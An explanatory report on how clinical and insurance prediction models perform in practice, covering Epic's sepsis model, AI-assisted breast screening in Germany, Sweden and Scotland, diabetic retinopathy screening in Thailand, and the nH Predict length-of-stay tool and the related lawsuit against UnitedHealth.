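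Epic also denied that the model was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers can see the full formula (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). A hospital can use the formula to check the arithmetic, but the formula alone doesn't show how often patients with a given score develop sepsis.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of the outcome. Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases, so a model fitted to these data learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise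 it. He added that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. A model can be perfectly calibrated to billing codes and still give the wrong risk of sepsis.

The timing of the scores matters even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they included only scores from before clinicians had ordered any antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests.

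In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the criteria. Their orders are in the record, so the model can raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspects sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. Some of the drop may instead be due to having fewer test results early in a stay. Either way, the model was of little use when a warning would have told the doctor something new.

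Official definitions of sepsis differ too. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and compared the same scores with three of them:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
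| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

A model that gave the right average risk under Sepsis-3 would overstate the average risk under SEP-1 by a factor of about 2.5. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, and its calibration was best under that definition. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was highest under SEP-1, so a hospital that chose its definition by AUC would have picked the one with the worst calibration.

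### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert each day. Three weeks after it, the hospitals had a third fewer patients but 43% more alerts, with 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) setting one off each day.

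The rate rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients were missing. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the rate would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the rise must come from new patients who were sicker, or whose illness the model scored like sepsis. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

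COVID-19 also changed what a correct alert meant, because the virus can cause sepsis by itself. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found viral sepsis in 28% of infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Mortality among patients with viral sepsis fell from about a third in the first months of the study to 15% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. Hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so a correct alert could still prompt treatment with antibiotics, which don't act on a virus.

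The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported getting more alerts than they could handle. The software could not detect that its patients had changed, so the people receiving the alerts had to decide whether to pause them. Pausing them for everyone also removed the warnings for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis.

### The second version and local training

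Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees. Epic developed it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the cases it could score:

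| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Septic patients without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

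At every site, the new version beat the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Even before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90, so the leakage that spoiled the first version seems much smaller. The new version did worst at Michigan and OHSU, the two specialist referral centres, whose patients are more complicated. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals found that the first version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

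A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases in Michigan, where catching 60% of them required a threshold of 14. Dutta and colleagues point out that 60 on the new score doesn't mean a 60% risk. At Mass General Brigham, the share of alerted patients who had sepsis never passed 50%, however high the threshold. They call the calibration relatively poor. The average error was 0.05, or five percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of patients have sepsis. Understated risks alone can't explain an error of that size, so the scores, read as probabilities, must often have been too high. Like lenders using a FICO score, hospitals have to work out from their own patients what each number means.

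The same study computed the AUC and a measure of precision every week for five and a half months and found no drift. This suggests that the model's ability to rank patients by risk held steady over one spring and summer, but it doesn't show whether the model stayed calibrated.

The most recent overall assessment is a meta-analysis in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. It pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget reports an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had claimed. Epic's tool for predicting readmissions scored 0.70, and its index of patients getting worse on the ward scored 0.79. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and pointed to the four-system validation, which came out after the review's search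 ended in August 2025. That reply is fair for hospitals that have switched, but according to Epic's own figures for August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### How the method of evaluation changes the score

A patient who stays a week gets hundreds of scores, and researchers have to decide which ones to count when they evaluate a model. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* shows that this choice affects the measured performance. The 2026 study applied a model trained on American intensive-care records, unchanged, to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. When the researchers counted every hourly score and checked whether sepsis followed within six hours, the AUC was 0.84 on American test data and 0.67 in Berlin. When they used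 a single score from six hours before onset, the Berlin AUC fell to 0.61.

The fall from 0.84 to 0.67 suggests that the model transferred poorly, though the two figures aren't fully comparable. The Berlin records had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and the outcome was slightly different.

Many studies use only each patient's highest score, so patients who stay longer have more chances to get a high one. If each score independently had a 5% chance of falsely crossing the threshold, a patient with four scores would have a 19% chance of at least one false alert, and a patient with twenty would have a 64% chance. Real scores taken minutes apart are far from independent, so the effect is weaker, but it can still distort a comparison between long and short stays.

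*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested the second version of Epic's model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Using the hourly scores gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been useful.

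The hour-by-hour figures from hospitals with local training are much better, at 0.84 for Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.86 for the four health systems. Local training may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the Tufts researchers compared patients at the same point in their stay, which is harder than comparing a patient who has just arrived with one about to go home.

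### Sepsis Watch and a model for children

Duke University's hospitals built their own model, Sepsis Watch, which has performed better at outside hospitals than the Berlin model did. Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it to 205,005 emergency visits at Summa Health, a community hospital group, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. Emergency departments are an easier setting because their patients range from people with sprained ankles to people with organ failure. Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.90 in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill. Sepsis Watch's precision, averaged over all thresholds, was only 18% to 25%. Neither AUC nor average precision measures calibration.

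*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared visits to two emergency departments before and after a commercial sepsis model for children began sending alerts. The model predicted less accurately than its vendor had reported. Even so, children with sepsis got fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alerts began, and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of children with sepsis (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. A mediocre model can apparently still be useful if its alerts bring a team to the bedside.

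### When an alert changes the outcome

When staff act on an alert and prevent sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert and 20 of them would develop sepsis without intervention. If early antibiotics prevent it in 8 of those 20, the record shows 12 cases. But the staff's response to an alert can also add cases to the record.

Suppose the alert also leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. Under Sepsis-3, a culture and antibiotics count as a suspected infection, and a suspected infection with failing organs counts as sepsis. The record then shows 22 cases, 10 of which were recorded only because of the alert.

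In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy, and say there is no standard solution. They find it somewhat reassuring that the overall rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. But the rate could also have stayed the same because prevented cases and extra diagnoses cancelled out. And if a hospital retrains the model on records from years when alerts were running, it probably builds the effects of the old alerts into the new scores.

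The cleanest way to avoid the problem is to run the model without showing anyone its scores, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. The four hospital systems in the 2026 study could not do this because their staff already depended on the alerts.

The same difficulty affects claims that alerts save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies covering many kinds of alert, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of Epic's first version that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but warn that staff who are looking for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. If 15 of a hospital's 100 septic patients die, diagnosing another 25 who were never in danger would lower its death rate from 15% to 12% without saving anyone.

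### What silence means

When no alert appears, a nurse could take it to mean that the patient is at low risk or that the model can't tell. With the first version in Michigan, the absence of an alert was very weak evidence of low risk, because patients without one had a 5.4% risk of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients. It is better evidence with the second version. At that version's 60% thresholds, between 1% and 3% of patients without an alert developed sepsis.

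That figure leaves out the patients the model couldn't score. Epic found that its second version gives erratic scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and recommends discarding those scores. This is abstention under a fixed rule about missing data, like FICO's refusal to score a thin credit file. In Michigan, 30.1% of septic patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour and so never had a usable score. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it caught only 42% of all septic patients. Many of the unscored patients were probably so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a nurse waiting for one couldn't tell a missing score from a low one.

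Elsewhere, the models fill in missing values and still produce a score. The one tested in Berlin reuses the patient's last measurement or, if there isn't one, the average from its American training data. It also receives a marker for each missing value, so it can learn that doctors tend to order certain tests for sicker patients. Doctors at another hospital may order tests differently, but the output is still an ordinary risk score. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's second version also accepted most missing values as they were, and it treated a blank oxygen entry as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. That is usually true, but a patient whose oxygen supply nobody had recorded would look healthier than they were.

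A hospital could fix part of this cheaply by showing "no score: blood count missing" on the screen and having a nurse check those patients. It would be harder to detect patients whose records are complete but unlike those in the training data, as many patients' records were in the spring of 2020. Some breast-screening software does have a separate category for uncertain scans, which it leaves to radiologists.

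## Breast-screening software that leaves uncertain scans to radiologists

Breast-screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and, if the suspicion holds, recall the woman for more tests. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans. Vara, a Berlin company, sells software that labels some scans normal, flags others as suspicious and leaves the rest unclassified.

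### Two thresholds and the gap between them

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this approach decision referral. The software scores each woman's scans from 0 to 1 for how suspicious they look. It labels the scans normal if the score is below a lower threshold. If the score is above an upper threshold but the radiologist has judged the scans unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net prompts a second look. Radiologists read everything in between without input from the software. The alert comes only after the radiologist has made a judgment, which limits automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion.

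The researchers set both thresholds using past scans with known outcomes. In their main setting, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. The score therefore doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, but the thresholds stay valid only if new scans get scores similar to the old ones.

Suppose 1,000 women come for screening and 6 have cancer. The table shows what happens when the lower threshold moves and the upper one stays fixed. The numbers of healthy women are based on the rates Leibig and colleagues found at two sites that played no part in developing the software. The numbers of missed cancers are based on the assumption that the threshold misses exactly the share it was set to miss.

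| Share of cancers below the lower threshold | Healthy women labelled normal | Women with cancer labelled normal | Wrong "normal" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 734 | 0.30 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 3% | 626 | 0.18 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 2% | 528 | 0.12 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 1% | 442 | 0.06 | 1 in 7,400 |

Going from 3% to 1% prevents about one wrong label for every 8,300 women screened. But the software also stops labelling the scans of 184 healthy women in every 1,000, and radiologists have to read those without its help.

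Lowering the upper threshold finds more cancers but also produces more false alerts. At the main setting, about 20 of the 994 healthy women score above the threshold. Lowering it so that 5% of healthy women score above it would raise this to about 50. In the researchers' simulation, that change increased the share of known cancers found from 89.8% to 92.1% and the share of healthy women wrongly judged suspicious from 5.7% to 7.9%.

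In the main setting, the software gives an opinion on about 650 of the 1,000 women, a coverage of 65%. About 20 of those opinions are wrong, so the selective risk is about 3%. If the lower threshold moves to 1%, coverage falls to about 47%. The software then misses fewer cancers, but the selective risk rises above 4% because the same 20 false alerts are divided by fewer opinions. A single error rate is misleading because it counts a missed cancer the same as a false alert, which a radiologist can dismiss in a minute or two, so a clinic needs to know the two rates separately.

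In the simulation, when the software had to judge every scan at the two outside sites, it found 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average single radiologist, and raised more false alarms. When it judged only the scans it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together found 89.8% and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone.

That result assumes radiologists accept every label and alert. It also counts only cancers that screening had found, so it leaves out any that both radiologists missed. Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors. Decision referral has the same weakness as Chow's rule, since an unusual scan can still get a confidently low score.

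### PRAIM: the software at 12 German sites

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Vara's software in everyday use. The study, known as PRAIM, included 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each woman, each radiologist chose whether to read the scans in Vara's viewer or in the usual software. A woman counted as screened with AI if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

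| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women.

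In the AI group, the software labelled 59.4% of women's scans normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, and left the other 39% unlabelled. Radiologists still read every scan, spending a median of 16 seconds on those labelled normal and 30 seconds on those left unlabelled.

The safety net covered 3,959 women. Radiologists had already flagged many of these scans, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. They changed their assessments of 1,077 scans, and 204 of those women had cancer, about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two or three years of follow-up to learn whether they were right.

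Among the 154,891 women whose scans the software labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700. The software also scored the scans in the group without AI, but radiologists reading in their usual viewer didn't have its label in front of them. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 "normal" scans in that group, or one in about 4,300. We would expect this difference if the label made radiologists less watchful. But the cancer counts are small, and a radiologist who noticed something odd may have switched viewers.

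Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Those 20 cancers would have been missed, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. A "normal" label would then be final, because no radiologist would check it for errors.

### What the radiologists' choice leaves open

Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the normal scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because marks made in one viewer didn't display well in another, which was awkward when colleagues met to discuss a suspicious case, and because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This switching meant that the group without AI contained more of the women who were likely to have cancer.

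The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read the scans and on whether the software had labelled the scans normal. Reweighting reversed the difference in recall rates, from 16% higher with AI to 2.5% lower.

Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results, but adjustment can account only for the factors it includes. Scans without a "normal" label range from slightly unclear to alarming, and radiologists may have chosen a viewer according to what they saw. The researchers also ran a placebo check, in which the software should have shown no effect. The estimate was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so it is hard to rule out a bias large enough to explain a good part of the 17.6%.

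A higher detection rate can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have caused harm. A better test of screening is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Those figures aren't available for PRAIM yet.

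### MASAI: a randomised trial with a different division of work

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening, so radiologists' preferences could not affect who was in which group. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, MASAI used a system called Transpara, which scores scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. It assessed every scan, including those that two radiologists read.

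*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

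The trial was designed to show that AI support didn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. It did not show that the rate fell. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the raw counts (82 against 93), but chance could explain a difference of that size.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Most of the rise came from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76)). That figure would overstate the software's benefit if many of the extra cancers were harmless, but the gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ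 ones, which makes this less likely.

MASAI makes the German increase in detection more believable because it found a similar effect when radiologists couldn't choose which women were in which group. But it tested a different company's software, used for a different purpose, so it provides no direct evidence that giving no result for uncertain scans is better than scoring every scan.

### When the X-ray machine changes

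Thresholds can go wrong, as one did in a test at a screening service in north-east Scotland. Mia, a system from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, scored three years of past scans from NHS Grampian, covering 55,916 women. It ranked them very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had actually recalled. Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on the model of X-ray machine the service used.

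Kheiron then used some of the Grampian scans to set a higher threshold, which revealed a second problem. During the three years, the service had upgraded the software on four of its five X-ray machines, at different times. At the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. Mia had not changed, and the upgrade had no obvious effect on the radiologists who read the same scans.

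The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. The recall rate in the test data then fell to 13.0%, and Mia caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first radiologist caught 86.1% of them with a recall rate of only 5.4%. Kheiron needed scans from 35 more women with cancer to make the second threshold reliable, because so few had been screened since the upgrade.

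Such changes are probably common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered most of the machines in the UK's screening programme (498) and found that settings differed between machines and that software versions changed over time. The audit didn't measure how this affected any AI system, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem with Google's mammography system. After testing the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, the researchers ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

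The effect of a shift in scores on decision referral depends on its direction. If a machine upgrade raised all the scores, as in Grampian, fewer scans would fall below the lower threshold and more would trigger false alerts. Radiologists would notice the extra work. If an upgrade lowered the scores, the software would label more cancers normal and raise fewer alerts, and radiologists might not notice the problem because they would have less work.

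A clinic can look for both problems without waiting to learn who had cancer. Vara set its software's thresholds to label about 60% of scans normal and flag about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and it monitored the output during PRAIM. A sudden change in those percentages would suggest that the scores had shifted, but it could also mean that a different group of women was coming for screening, so someone would still have to find the cause.

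### What the FDA requires for updates

The screening software changes too. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and replaced the underlying models three times. *Performance across different versions* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, this update would send more of those cancers to a second radiologist. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers (45.0% and 44.5%).

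In the United States, a company normally needs a new FDA clearance to change cleared software in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It assesses and records smaller changes itself. Since December 2022, federal law has also let a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

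A plan of this kind could cover new thresholds for new X-ray machines, but these rules apply when a company changes its own product. In Grampian, the change was in the images Mia received, so the rules would not have prompted anyone to test it again. The hospital would have to tell the AI company about the upgrade, or notice the jump in recalls.

### When a referral means another journey

In the German programme, abstention has almost no downside, because two radiologists read every scan anyway. When Google tested software in Thailand to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, the clinics had no specialist on site. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks. Google's system was meant to give a result in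 ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with the conditions in which nurses worked. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any below a certain standard. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

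It is reasonable for the system to abstain on a blurred photograph, since a confident answer could miss a disease that leads to blindness. But the clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

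Google's researchers responded by working with clinic staff on new procedures, such as training nurses to use judgment in borderline cases. They also considered adjusting the model to work better on imperfect images. Either change would spare some patients the journey, at the risk of missing disease in others.

In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Of the 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for eye disease, poor vision or images that the system couldn't grade. Thailand has few specialists, so a healthy patient referred only because of a bad photograph takes an appointment that someone with failing sight may need.

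## nH Predict and the length of care an insurer will pay for

After a stroke or a broken hip, many older Americans go from the hospital to a nursing home for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, typically covers up to 100 days of this care. More than half of Medicare's members have a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs with public money. These plans usually require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer has to approve the admission in advance. The insurer then reviews the patient's progress and can stop paying before the patient or the nursing home thinks it is time to leave.

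The dispute over these decisions centres on nH Predict, a program that projects how long a patient will stay. Its owner, naviHealth, manages post-hospital care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from Ross and Herman's (2023) series for the health news site STAT, which drew on internal documents and former employees.

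### From a questionnaire to a discharge date

A naviHealth case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation into nH Predict, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use a spoon or get to the toilet. The program looks for similar people in a database of about six million past patients, then estimates the patient's physical and mental abilities, hours of therapy, length of stay and discharge date. NaviHealth runs it while the patient is in the hospital and again when the patient reaches the nursing home.

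nH Predict projected 16.6 days of care for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes at the time showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her the money.

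NaviHealth says it doesn't use the program to decide coverage, only to tell families and nursing homes what care a patient may need. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that it was helpful for that, but they objected to managers treating the projected date as a deadline after the 2020 sale.

### Why a good average can be wrong for a patient

A projection that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular person, as with the loan applicants whose expiring contracts nobody had recorded. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the database, but half need 10 days of care and half need 24 because they can't tolerate the usual painkillers. The program projects 17 days for everyone, and an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts off half the patients a week too early.

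The projections that Ross and Herman quote are single figures, some given to a tenth of a day. A range, such as 10 to 24 days, would at least give the insurer a reason to check again before it stopped paying. Even a range from the first day would go out of date if the patient caught pneumonia in the second week. Some facts ought to decide how long the insurer pays, whatever the database contains. A trade group for nursing homes described a patient with a projection of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that, and the plan did not cover the extra days.

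Another weakness of the database is that the length of a past patient's stay doesn't measure how much care that patient needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that people also leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. NaviHealth said its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so it may contain stays that insurers cut short. If everyone in the example left when payment stopped, the records would show 50 stays of 10 days and 50 of 17, an average of 13.5. An insurer that followed a projection fitted to those records would stop paying for the next patients even sooner. NaviHealth hasn't disclosed enough about its data to show whether this happens.

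As of 2023, the company had also published no study comparing projected stays with what happened to patients, so nobody outside it could tell whether the projections were accurate on average, let alone whether they had kept up with changes in patients or treatment.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023 and want to represent everyone in the same position.

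The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the company "denies any use of nH Predict" in its answer. This denial is broader than what naviHealth told STAT, but it presumably refers only to use in deciding coverage.

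UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case because no plaintiff had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal. Judge John Tunheim excused them because, on the facts they alleged, nobody could complete the process. They alleged that the company answered each successful appeal with a new denial and paid the few claims that got near the end, and at this stage he had to assume their allegations were true.

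He then dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law already regulates what a plan must cover and how it decides, and it overrides state law on the same subject. The two surviving claims, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, where it told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made these decisions. The company asked for reconsideration or clarification, and Tunheim confirmed this narrow scope, according to a September 2025 ruling (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate, and proving it would not be enough on its own.

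The case has since moved to discovery, in which the parties hand over evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* dates the main order to March 9, 2026. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the company must produce documents on how nH Predict works, how it oversees its use of AI, and whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused the request for documents on employees' incentives to use the program. At the time of the order, the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

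### What the "90% error rate" measures

The complaint in the nH Predict lawsuit alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against denied claims, which many accounts misreport as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals, and even if both succeed, they are almost no evidence of how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

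*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions on nursing home admission in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors or nursing homes appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

Out of 1,000 such denials, 180 lead to an appeal and 171 end in a reversal. Suppose that every reversal corrects a mistake and that the nine denials the insurers upheld were right. The error rate then depends on the 820 denials that nobody appealed:

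| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 171 | 17% |
| 25% | 376 | 38% |
| 50% | 581 | 58% |
| 100% | 991 | 99% |

All four rows are consistent with the same 95%. This is the selective labels problem again, because a denial is reviewed only if someone appeals it. People may appeal mainly when their case is strong, which would put the true rate towards the top of the table. But some of the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, or have no relative to make the phone calls. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal included records it hadn't seen, or because paying costs less than contesting the appeal.

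Reversal rates also vary widely. For the same month, insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, with rehabilitation rates ranging from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another (ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*). Insurers had denied these more expensive kinds of care far more often, refusing 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*).

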